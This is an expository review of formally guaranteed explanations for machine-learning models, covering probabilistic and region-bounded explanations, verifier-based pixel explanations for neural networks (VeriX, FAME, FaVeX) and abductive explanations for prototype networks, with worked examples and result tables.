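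Tolerating exceptions makes explanations shorter but doesn't make them easier to find. When no exceptions are allowed, a solver can reject an explanation at the first counterexample, whereas checking a δ-relevant set requires computing how much of the covered probability belongs to each class. For models given as logical circuits, with all inputs equally likely, deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set of a given size is NP^PP-complete. The class NP^PP combines searching with counting, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as finding the shortest sufficient explanation. Counting is easy for a decision tree, but finding the smallest δ-relevant set is still NP-hard.

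The guarantee depends on the distribution as well as the model. The reported and counted precision of Anchors' rules differed by up to 0.34, at least partly because they were calculated over different distributions. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may have to reassess explanations in every new setting, because the relevant distribution may be unknown when the model is trained.

For example, a rule might have a precision of 99% at a general hospital, where its only exceptions are patients with kidney disease, who make up 1% of the patients it covers. At a clinic where they make up 30%, the same rule for the same model would have a precision of 70%, and the clinic couldn't tell this from the rule.

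If the population changes but no covered input becomes more than k times as likely as before, the share of exceptions to a rule grows at most k-fold. For example, if k is 5, a rule with 1% exceptions can have at most 5% after the change. This bound doesn't apply when inputs that had a probability of zero start to occur, because no finite k covers that increase.

### Stating where an explanation holds

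Researchers can specify the region in which an explanation applies instead of deciding which inputs are realistic. For neural networks, they often set a maximum distance from the explained input. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, use a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every feature. The box is meant for explanations such as LIME's, whose range is otherwise unclear.

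Let f be the model and g the simple model that explains it. The explanation is faithful at an input x if:

> |f(x) − g(x)| < ε

where the user chooses the tolerance ε. The purity of a box is the share of its volume in which the explanation is faithful. Havasi and colleagues look for a large box that contains the explained input and has a purity of, say, at least 99%.

They prove that finding even approximately the largest box can require an enormous number of queries to the model. In the worst case the number grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is about 185,000 for 20 features and 155 million for 30. They therefore settle for a large box, which they find as follows:

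1. Find an interval for each feature separately, with the other features fixed at their values in the explained input.
2. Combine features into larger groups step by step, using the intervals found so far to limit the search.
3. At each step, sample inputs, check where the explanation is faithful, and find a box that contains many faithful inputs and no unfaithful ones.
4. Test the box with new random inputs. If the explanation is unfaithful at any of them, add these inputs to the sample and look for a smaller box.

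A box must pass the test with every sampled input. If its purity were below 99%, the chance of passing with 459 inputs would be less than 1%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The algorithm uses more inputs when it has to repeat the test, so that repetition doesn't weaken the guarantee.

In the experiments, the boxes were significantly larger than those of earlier methods and covered more of the region where real data lie. The boxes also exposed misleading explanations. If a feature is wrongly marked as unimportant, the explanation stops being faithful as soon as that feature changes much, so the box is narrow in that direction. A user who sees the box's limits can tell that the explanation doesn't extend far.

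A box doesn't cover inputs outside it, but its boundaries show which inputs those are. The unfaithful 1% inside it is harder to notice. If an unfaithful area takes up 0.1% of the volume, there is a 63% chance that 459 random inputs will all miss it. Purity also measures volume rather than the number of people, so a small area could contain many real cases while much of the box contains none. Impossible combinations inside the box count as much as common ones, so the impossible-input objection applies to purity too. These combinations can make an explanation look more or less faithful than it is for real inputs.

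### Rare inputs, errors and attacks

Whether it is safe to ignore an input depends on why it seems impossible. The way the data are stored rules out some combinations. If a form accepts exactly one month, no record can contain two, so excluding such records is safe. But the rule against prescribing drugs A and B together only describes what doctors should do, and somebody may prescribe both by mistake. The shortened explanation "the patient takes A" would cover that patient, even if the model makes a different prediction for the combination.

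Data entry errors can give a model inputs that describe no real person. If a typing error records a married man as a husband who has never married, the model will still classify him, and the decision will still affect him. Rudin and Shaposhnik mention cases in which data entry errors led to prisoners being denied parole. For safety purposes, the relevant inputs are all those that the system will accept, including impossible ones.

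An operator can close part of this gap by checking every new input against the constraints. Yu and colleagues' method identifies which constraints an explanation relies on. If the system refers every input that violates one of these constraints to a person, the shortened explanation is sufficient for all the inputs the model still decides. Counting the referrals also shows how often inputs that were assumed to be impossible occur. Without this check, the operator can only assume that future inputs will satisfy constraints learned from past data.

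A probability can be enough when the model is used on much the same population as the one on which the probability was measured, and when occasional exceptions are acceptable. A company that wants to know why its model selects customers for a mailing can accept a rule that fails for 1% of them. A hospital that applies such a rule to 50,000 patients should expect about 500 exceptions. The hospital may accept these if they are scattered at random and a doctor reviews each case anyway. But if the exceptions are all patients who take the same two drugs, the hospital should state the exception or add the missing feature.

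An input's low probability offers little protection when someone chooses inputs on purpose. A fraudster who discovers one combination of values that the model approves can submit it a thousand times, however rare it was in the data. Where fraud is a risk, the check should cover every input that a fraudster could submit.

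## Guaranteed explanations for neural networks and their price

Checking every input that an explanation covers is especially hard for neural networks. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) mentions an earlier attempt that handled only a network that told two handwritten digits apart and had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units. Researchers can now produce guaranteed explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but most of these guarantees cover only small changes to the explained input, and a single explanation can take hours.

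### A neural network as constraints

A neural network computes weighted sums and passes each one through a simple function. In this research the function is usually a ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The small network for "x1 or x2" contains one ReLU, which turns x1 + x2 − 0.5 into an output t. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write it as follows, where t and s cannot be negative and z is either 0 or 1:

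> x1 + x2 − 0.5 = t − s
>
> if z = 1, then t ≤ 0
>
> if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

The class is 1 exactly when t is above zero. The variable s records how far the sum falls below zero, and z is a switch that forces either t or s to be zero. Without the switch, the solver could take the input (0,0), whose sum is −0.5, and set t to 1 and s to 1.5. The input would then seem to get class 1, although the network does not give it that class.

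To test the explanation "x1 = 1", the solver looks for a solution with x1 = 1 and class 0, which means t = 0. The first line becomes x2 + 0.5 = −s. The left side is at least 0.5 and the right side is at most 0, so there is no solution and the explanation is sufficient. For "x2 = 0", the line becomes x1 − 0.5 = −s. Setting x1 to 0 and s to 0.5 solves it, so the solver returns the counterexample (0,0).

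Each switch gives the solver two cases to consider, so twenty ReLUs already allow about a million combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete. However, many switches are unnecessary. With x1 fixed at 1, the sum in the example lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the ReLU always passes it on unchanged and the solver can drop the switch. *Slice and Explain* (2026) and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) both study how such bounds can help the solver.

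Solvers built for neural networks are called verifiers. Many of them combine bounds with case splits, in a procedure known as branch and bound:

1. The verifier computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over every other class, across all the inputs in question. If the bound is positive, there is no counterexample.
2. It also tries to find a counterexample directly, by changing the input step by step in whichever direction reduces the lead.
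3. If neither attempt succeeds, it picks a ReLU whose sum could be positive or negative, and treats the two possibilities as separate problems with tighter bounds.
4. It continues until it has settled every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

### Limiting how far the other features may move

Engineers developed verifiers mainly to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters its class. A distance-restricted explanation asks for the same thing, except that some features stay fixed. For an input v with class c, a set X of features is sufficient within distance ε if:

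> for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then κ(x) = c

If the pixels of an image have values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.05 lets each free pixel change by up to 5% of the full range. All the free pixels may change at once.

Under this definition, any adversarial example within distance ε must change at least one cited feature, because the explanation guarantees the same prediction within that distance as long as the cited features stay fixed. Conversely, for each feature in an abductive explanation, there is an adversarial example that changes that feature and no other cited feature. VeriX has to find these examples to show that the cited features are needed, so it returns one for each. If the input has no adversarial example within ε, the abductive explanation is empty.

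A smaller ε allows shorter explanations, because any explanation that is sufficient for a large ε is also sufficient for a smaller one. Wu and colleagues show this for a handwritten "0". As they reduce ε from 100% to 10% and then to 5%, more pixels become irrelevant. At 1%, all pixels are irrelevant, so the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the user, since a suitable value depends on the application.

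The proof covers only inputs within a distance ε of the original. Suppose Clive's debts are 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank would approve him if they were below 0.40. With an ε of 0.05, the proof covers debts only down to 0.45, so an explanation of his rejection can leave them out. Bessie matches Clive in everything except her debts, which are 0.30, so the bank approves her loan. The explanation of Clive's rejection is sufficient within ε, but everything it states is also true of Bessie.

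The restriction also affects what a highlighted pixel means. Wu and colleagues computed their explanations of digits with an ε of 5%, so a highlighted pixel is one that could help flip the class through changes too faint for most people to notice. They suggest that the network uses certain dark pixels around a "2" to rule out a "0" or a "3", but turning a black pixel white is a change of 100%, far more than the 5% they allowed.

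### Testing pixels one at a time

VeriX uses the deletion algorithm and answers its queries with a verifier called Marabou. It first changes each pixel separately and records how much the network's confidence drops, then tries to free the least influential pixels first. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, the explanations found this way averaged 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes each. When VeriX tested the pixels in random order, the average was 294 pixels. For traffic signs, with an ε of only 0.5%, the explanations averaged 357 of 1,024 pixels and took an average of 14 minutes.

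Anchors needed less than half a minute per image, but its explanations were longer, at 495 pixels for digits and 558 for traffic signs. Wu and colleagues tested 100 explanations for each type of image by replacing the pixels outside the explanation with parts of other pictures. After 1,000 replacements per explanation, only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic sign explanations had no counterexample. In one case, the network classified an altered "keep right" sign as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

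The comparison reports 100% robustness for VeriX, but that figure covers only changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel, whereas Anchors was tested by replacing whole backgrounds. VeriX's guarantee does not apply to such replacements, so its explanations might have failed that test too.

VeriX can also explain a network that outputs a number. Wu and colleagues applied it to one that uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. Here the explanation guarantees that the estimate changes by no more than a chosen amount. It included the painted lines, as expected, but also empty tarmac at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues think the network also has to check where the centreline is absent.

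### Testing many pixels at once

An image with 1,024 pixels needs 1,024 queries if the algorithm tests them one by one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reduce the cost with a successor called VeriX+:

- It tries to free half of the pixels at once. If this fails, it splits that half into smaller groups and tries again. This saves queries when many neighbouring pixels in the order are irrelevant, but takes more queries than single tests if every pixel matters.
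- It looks for counterexamples in the most likely rival class first, because one success is enough to end the query.
- It orders the pixels by bounds on how much a change of up to ε can lower the predicted class's score. VeriX had ordered them by the effect of blacking out or inverting a pixel, which is usually a far larger change.

The table compares the two for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Sizes are average pixel counts, excluding images with no adversarial example within ε.

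| Images | Pixels per image | ε | VeriX: size | VeriX: time | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 5% | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 1% | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1% | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |

Splitting the pixels into groups saved most of the computing time, and the better order made the explanations shorter. But an explanation for CIFAR-10 still contained more than half the image.

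A group of features must be tested as a whole because features that are irrelevant individually can matter together. For "x1 or x2" at the input (1,1), varying either feature alone never changes the class, but varying both can. An algorithm that tested each feature separately and then freed every one that passed would return an empty explanation, which is wrong because the input (0,0) gets a different class.

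*FAME* avoids this mistake with bounds that add up the worst possible effect of each pixel. Suppose the strongest rival class trails by at least 5 points before any pixel varies, and freeing pixels A, B and C can reduce its deficit by at most 2, 2 and 3 points. A and B can be freed together, because the rival would still trail by at least 1 point. C has to stay in the explanation for now, because freeing all three could reduce the deficit by up to 7 points. *FAME* frees a batch in this way, recomputes the bounds for the smaller set of possible changes, and repeats. The bounds are conservative, so the explanation may keep unnecessary pixels, but it is always sufficient.

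On a convolutional network for traffic signs, *FAME* took 7 seconds and returned explanations of 322 pixels on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and returned 338. On a traffic-sign network without convolutions, *FAME* was still about ten times faster, but its explanations averaged 333 pixels and those from VeriX+ averaged 313. This result contradicts the paper's claim that its explanations are consistently smaller.

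*FAME* cites two other ways to reduce the computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* computes explanations on a smaller network, built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and enlarges this network if the explanation is too long. Other researchers train networks to output a short sufficient set of features with each prediction. Training encourages these sets to be sufficient but does not guarantee it, so a verifier still has to check them.

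### When the verifier runs out of time

Verifiers usually work with a time limit. If the limit expires, VeriX keeps the feature in the explanation, because it has no proof that the feature can safely vary. The explanation remains sufficient but may be longer than necessary. Explanations from a faster verifier that uses only bounds and no case splits are also sufficient but may be longer. When Wu and colleagues used one on handwritten digits, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

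On large networks, timeouts can determine almost the whole explanation. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs and an ε of 25% in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). The standard algorithm kept an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, although the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them. A reader who took this for an abductive explanation would believe that the network needed all 452 pixels, which the algorithm had not shown for any of them.

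De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups:

- Invariant pixels can all vary together without changing the class.
- Counterfactual pixels are those for which the verifier found a counterexample.
- Unknown pixels are those for which it ran out of time.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown pixels, marked separately. The FaVeX algorithm also lets the unknown pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find because the verifier can change more pixels at once. For the same digit classifier, explanations averaged 457 pixels, with 207 counterfactual and 249 unknown, and took 74 minutes each instead of about four hours. These averages come from only three images.

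FaVeX saves time by reusing work from earlier queries. Successive queries usually differ by only one pixel, so it starts each query from the case splits of the previous one. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the altered image that came closest to another class in the previous query, and at first changes only the new pixel. On small networks with 20 or 100 ReLUs, FaVeX computed standard explanations up to 16 times faster than its competitors.

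### How large a network can be

Published results now include networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs. In the following table, the VeriX results use only bounds, and the FaVeX results come from networks trained to withstand small changes, which makes the networks easier to verify.

| Method | Images | ReLUs | ε | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | handwritten digits | 51,000 | 3% | 31 minutes |
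| VeriX | traffic signs | 106,000 | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 3% | 19 minutes |
| FaVeX | handwritten digits | 230,000 | 25% | 74 minutes |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 6% | 1.8 hours |

The largest of these networks has seven layers and 17 million parameters, and processes images of 32 × 32 pixels. *FAME* adds explanations for a small residual network (a deeper design with connections that skip layers) and describes them as the first for such a complex architecture. But *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) both state that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

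These two papers use networks that are easier to explain. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, one for each feature. The verifier can then check each small network separately, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to models in which small groups of features share a network. If the groups overlap in a suitable way, the number of queries needed for a shortest explanation grows linearly instead of exponentially. But the guarantees help only people who can use an additive model.

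### Explanations made of pixels

An explanation that lists 554 of 1,024 pixels is hard to use, but its length can still be a sign that the prediction may be wrong. Wu and colleagues found that a digit classifier's explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, a simple program used explanation length and the network's confidence to tell them apart with 82% accuracy.

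Training a network to resist adversarial examples shortened its explanations for correctly classified digits from an average of 177 pixels to 128. The share of these digits that needed no explanation, because they had no adversarial example within ε, rose from 4% to 52%. Long explanations are therefore partly a result of the network's fragility, which a better search algorithm cannot fix.

A person may learn little from even a short list of pixels. VeriX often highlighted the arrow or number in the middle of traffic signs, which makes sense to a driver, but for digits it highlighted pixels scattered across the background. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels are the wrong unit for human readers and give guarantees in terms of prototypes instead.

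Another option, which *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Bassan and Katz, is to group neighbouring pixels into bundles and fix or free each bundle as a whole. The explanations contain more pixels, because one important pixel keeps its whole bundle in the explanation, but they are easier to interpret. Soria and colleagues object that the method still relies on computationally demanding solver queries and that its explanations remain at the level of pixels.

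Bundles also don't solve a more basic problem, which is that the explanation fixes the exact brightness or colour of every cited pixel. A second photograph of the same traffic sign will almost never match a hundred of those pixels exactly, so in practice the explanation covers only slightly altered copies of one picture. It can show which parts of that picture made the prediction stable, but it gives hardly any guidance about the next picture the camera takes.

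### Errors in the solver and the translation

A guarantee depends on the verifier being right when it reports that no counterexample exists. Wu and colleagues prove that VeriX's explanations are sufficient if this condition holds. If the verifier stops too early, the explanation becomes longer, but a programming error in the verifier can cause the explanation to omit a feature that the prediction depends on.

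Rounding is a subtler source of error. Constraints usually describe exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 0.00000000000000006 instead of 0. If a network returned class 1 whenever this sum was positive, the verifier would calculate class 0, but the deployed network would return class 1. The difference matters only when two classes are almost tied, but an explanation that covers millions of inputs may well include some near-ties. One precaution is to require the predicted class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error.

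*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* points out that even complete verifiers, which in principle settle every query, often work with numerical tolerances. A verifier that treats any lead below one millionth as zero may miss a counterexample in which another class wins by less than that.

The verifier also checks a translation of the network, which may differ from the deployed version. For example, Wu and colleagues have to leave out softmax, the last step of their classifiers, which turns the scores into probabilities. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the prediction because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. Replacing the whole network with a simpler imitation is riskier. *FAME* warns that explanations computed on the imitation may not be valid for the original, even if the solver makes no mistake.

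Users can check some of this themselves. If the verifier reports a counterexample, they can run that input through the deployed network and see whether the class changes. If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, they can attack the explanation by altering only the uncited features. A successful attack exposes an error in the verifier, the translation or the explanation algorithm, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. Stronger assurance requires the verifier to produce a proof that a small, separate program can check. Users then no longer have to trust the verifier's code, only the proof checker and the translation of the network.

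## Image models that explain by prototypes or heatmaps

Prototype networks compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and explain the prediction by showing the best matches, which are easier to read than a list of pixels. Heatmap methods colour the regions of a picture that mattered most to the prediction. Both kinds of explanation can also fit a different prediction.

### How a prototype network classifies a picture

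Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, the first network built around prototypical parts. They compare its reasoning to that of an ornithologist who points out the telling features of a bird. It works in three stages:

1. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version that takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. With a grid of 7 × 7, each patch corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels.
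2. A prototype layer compares every patch with every prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length. For each prototype it keeps only the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture, the prototype's activation.
3. A final layer multiplies each activation by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

If d is the distance between a patch and a prototype, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, then:

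> similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Training a prototype network requires only the class of each picture, so nobody has to mark beaks or wings. According to *This looks like what?*, a survey of these networks (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), training draws image patches towards prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training picture, so the network can show people part of a real photograph.

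ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest activations, along with heatmaps of where they matched. The number shown is fixed in advance, usually at the number of prototypes per class, which is often ten. But the final layer uses all the prototypes, so a network with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species adds up 2,000 contributions and shows ten of them.

### The royal penguin and the emperor penguin

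Soria and colleagues use an invented network with five prototypes and two classes to show what can go wrong. The names in the table are only there to help the reader, since a real network's prototypes have no names.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, picture 1 | Activation, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
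| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The encoder divides the first picture into four patches. The royal's beak has a similarity of 8 to the bottom right patch and at most 2 to the others, so its activation is 8. The totals are:

- emperor: 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 = 47
- royal: 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

The network predicts a royal penguin. If it shows only the most active prototype, its explanation is that the picture contains a royal's beak.

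In the second picture, the two emperor prototypes are much more active. The total for "royal" is still 115, but the total for "emperor" is now 10·6 + 10·7 + 7·1 = 137, so the network predicts an emperor penguin. The most active prototype is still the royal's beak, with an activation of 8, and the network gives the same explanation. The explanation fails consistency as well as sufficiency, as in the bank's letters to Bessie and Clive.

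More detail about the beak would not help. Elhadri and colleagues describe a fuller ProtoPNet display that adds similarity scores and class weights, but these are the same for the royal's beak in both pictures.

People often call prototype networks "interpretable by design" because the explanation is part of the computation, whereas LIME approximates the model from outside. The royal's beak did contribute 80 of the 115 points. But the prediction depends on comparing two totals, and the explanation shows only one contribution to one of them. A shortened list of SHAP values fails for much the same reason.

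### Stating enough of the internal representation

To repair such explanations, Soria and colleagues propose abductive latent explanations. ("Latent" refers to the encoder's internal description of the picture.) These apply the idea of an abductive explanation to activations and similarities instead of pixels. Let f be the encoder, v the explained picture and φ a condition that v's internal description meets. The explanation is sufficient if:

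> for every picture x: if f(x) meets φ, then κ(x) = c

The simplest kind, a top-k explanation, consists of the k highest activations and the condition that no other activation exceeds the lowest of these. ProtoPNet's display implies the same condition, but with a fixed k. Soria and colleagues instead add one prototype at a time, starting with the most active, until the prediction is certain.

The final layer is linear, so they can check this without a solver, using the same shortcut as for other linear classifiers. For each rival class, they set every prototype's activation to the allowed value that most favours the rival. If the predicted class still scores higher, the model cannot predict that rival for any allowed activations.

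For the first penguin picture, the check goes as follows:

- The explanation "royal's beak, 8" allows the other activations to be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case they are 8, 8, 8 and 0, in the order of the table. "Emperor" then wins by 216 to 120.
- The next most active prototype is the emperor's neck patch, with 3. Once the explanation includes it, the remaining activations can be at most 3. In the worst case "emperor" gets 81 and "royal" gets 95, so the explanation is sufficient.

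The result looks odd because it justifies "royal" partly by a feature of emperors. The neck patch is included because its low activation sets an upper limit on the activation of every less active prototype. A reader who sees only two matching pictures, and not the limit, would not understand why the neck patch is there.

### Using distances between prototypes

A second kind of explanation states how similar particular patches are to particular prototypes. The prototypes have known positions in the encoder's space, so the distance from a patch to one prototype also restricts its distance to the others. For a patch z and prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality says:

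> |d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

Suppose an image patch is at distance 1 from the royal's beak, which is at distance 5 from the emperor's neck patch. The image patch must then be between 4 and 6 away from the neck patch. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the neck patch is at most log(17/16), or about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for the beak. Knowing the image patch's distance from the beak is therefore enough to almost rule out the neck patch in that part of the picture.

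A poor match is much less informative. If the patch were at distance 5 from the royal's beak, its distance from the neck patch could be anything from 0 to 10.

Soria and colleagues also use a tighter method that combines several distances. Each known distance places the patch on the surface of a sphere around a prototype. With two distances, the patch must lie where the two surfaces meet, and these possible positions fit inside a smaller sphere. Each further distance shrinks this sphere or leaves it the same size.

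With either method, the algorithm adds pairs of a patch and a prototype until the bounds guarantee the prediction. It then tries removing each pair and keeps it only if the guarantee fails without it. The result, which Soria and colleagues call minimal, is minimal only with respect to their bounds. The check may fail without a certain pair because the bounds are too loose, even if no picture that fits the remaining pairs would get another class. The explanation is therefore sufficient but may contain more than it needs, as also happens when a verifier runs out of time.

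### How long the explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of activations in a top-k explanation and the average number of pairs when they used the triangle inequality. It shows both averages separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Patches | Activations: correct | Activations: wrong | Pairs: correct | Pairs: wrong |
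|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 16 | 9 | – | 6 | – |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 16 | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Pets | 370 | 49 | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 49 | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 49 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

On every dataset except the digits, the average top-k explanation needed more than ten activations. Soria and colleagues infer that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations for these models are misleading. The averages don't quite support this, because many explanations could need ten or fewer activations even where the average is 12, as it is for correctly classified cars.

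The check also works with activations instead of pictures. The worst case for a top-k explanation assumes that every unhelpful prototype is simultaneously as active as the explanation allows. There may be no picture that produces this pattern, just as there may be no applicant with the combination of features that a solver returns.

For CIFAR-10, the grid has only one patch, so a pair and an activation are the same thing. Top-k explanations of correct predictions needed 37 similarities on average, but with the triangle inequality about seven were enough for the same network. Much of the length of top-k explanations therefore came from allowing activations that the distances between prototypes rule out.

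On larger grids, pairs lose this advantage. Soria and colleagues later put the minimum at one pair per patch, since a prototype could otherwise be highly active in a patch missing from the explanation. Their average of six pairs for digits, on a grid of 16 patches, is below this minimum. For misclassified pets and birds, the explanation contained every possible pair, so it gave no more information than the complete internal description. On every other dataset with wrong predictions, those predictions also had longer explanations than correct ones, much as Wu and colleagues found with pixels.

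Soria and colleagues concede that explanations of this size are hardly readable. They see this as a finding about prototype networks, which need many components to guarantee a prediction, rather than a limitation of their method. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that both the networks and the method play a part. The bounds were also sometimes looser than necessary because Soria and colleagues allowed for noticeable errors in how existing software libraries calculate distances.

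### Other prototype networks

In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues extend the method to networks that measure similarity differently. Top-k explanations carry over unchanged, since they need only the activations, but the other bounds have to suit each design:

- TesNet measures the angle between a patch and a prototype. Angles obey a triangle inequality too, so the same reasoning works on the surface of a sphere.
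- Gaussian networks give each prototype a spread as well as a position. If the spread is equal in all directions, rescaling the similarities recovers ordinary distances.
- PIP-Net makes the similarities of each patch add up to 1. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, at most 0.1 is left for all the others.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest similarity, so that prototypes which match everywhere count for less. An upper bound on the activation combines the highest possible peak with the lowest possible average.

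PIP-Net also allows a shortcut because its weights are never negative and most are zero. The algorithm starts the explanation with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact total. It then only needs upper bounds on the other classes' totals, which it can compute because no activation can exceed 1.

The next table gives the average length of top-k explanations. Soria and colleagues could not train ProtoPool on flowers or pets.

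| Network | Accuracy on birds | Birds | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 | 257 | 63 |

(The figure for TesNet on pets follows from the reported share of 4.4%, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds.)

Explanation length depends heavily on the network's design. On birds, PIP-Net's explanations were about a seventeenth as long as ProtoPNet's, at almost the same accuracy. TesNet was the most accurate and needed fewer than a fifth as many activations as ProtoPNet. Lengths also varied widely between pictures. PIP-Net's average of 18 activations has a standard deviation of 38, so a few very long explanations must raise the average, and many of the rest may be short enough to read. With its shortcut, PIP-Net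 needed only 30 activations on pets.

Retraining matters as well. ProtoPNet's averages on birds, flowers and pets each differ by roughly 30% between the two papers, in both directions.

Top-k explanations took about two seconds or less to compute on average, whereas pixel-level guarantees can take hours even for much smaller pictures. The distance-based methods were slower than top-k. On birds, the sphere method took an average of 41 minutes per picture for ProtoPNet, and both distance-based methods exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

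### What the guarantee says about the picture

The method is fast because it takes the output of the encoder, by far the most complicated part of the network, as given and analyses only the two simple stages that follow. The guarantee still applies to every possible picture, without a distance limit, because any picture whose internal description meets the condition gets the same class. But nobody can tell whether a picture meets the condition just by looking at it. They have to run the encoder first, and then the network can produce the prediction as well.

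Dasgupta and colleagues require that it be possible to check whether an explanation applies to another input, and ideally a person should be able to do so too. "Contains a royal's beak" seems to pass this test, but the guarantee is about the statement "has an activation of 8 for prototype 4", which does not pass.

Exact values narrow the guarantee, as they do with pixels. For example, a beak activation of 7.9 would fall outside the explanation. Ranges would help. In the penguin example, the model predicts "royal" whenever the activation for the royal's beak is above 6.6 and every other activation is at most 3. That condition is just as safe as the one with exact values and covers many more pictures.

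A guarantee about activations also does not protect against small changes to the pixels. If a faint change lowered the beak's activation from 8 to 1 and altered no others, "emperor" would win by 47 to 45. This would not violate the guarantee, because the changed picture no longer meets its condition. To rule this out, a verifier would have to work out which activations the encoder can produce from slightly changed pictures, which brings back the computation needed to analyse the whole network.

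Even a correct statement about a prototype can mislead people about what the network has recognized. Elhadri and colleagues point out that people cannot tell from a match whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture. They reproduce an example in which ProtoTree, a related network, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of image parts that may look quite different to a person. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem by adding explanations of the prototypes themselves.

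Prototypes may also show the background. Elhadri and colleagues attribute this to biases in the training pictures, which could arise if, for example, one species nearly always appeared on water. An explanation based on a patch of water can then be sufficient, and it would correctly describe a network that recognizes the water rather than the species.

The location of a match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the picture and overlays it as a heatmap. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this assumes the encoder preserves the spatial location of information. In a deep network, the description of one patch can depend on pixels far outside that patch, so parts of the picture other than the highlighted beak may also have contributed to the score.

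The problem can be easy to see with vision transformers, encoders in which every image patch exchanges information with all the others. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two pictures for which ProtoPNet with such an encoder highlighted mostly areas outside the object. Two pictures are weak evidence of how common this is, but a proof that an activation was high enough would not have revealed that the highlighted areas were mostly outside the object.

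### Heatmaps that fit more than one class

Heatmaps (or saliency maps) are also common for ordinary image classifiers. Many use the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient determines a function only up to an additive constant, so without that constant, the same heatmap can accompany different classes.

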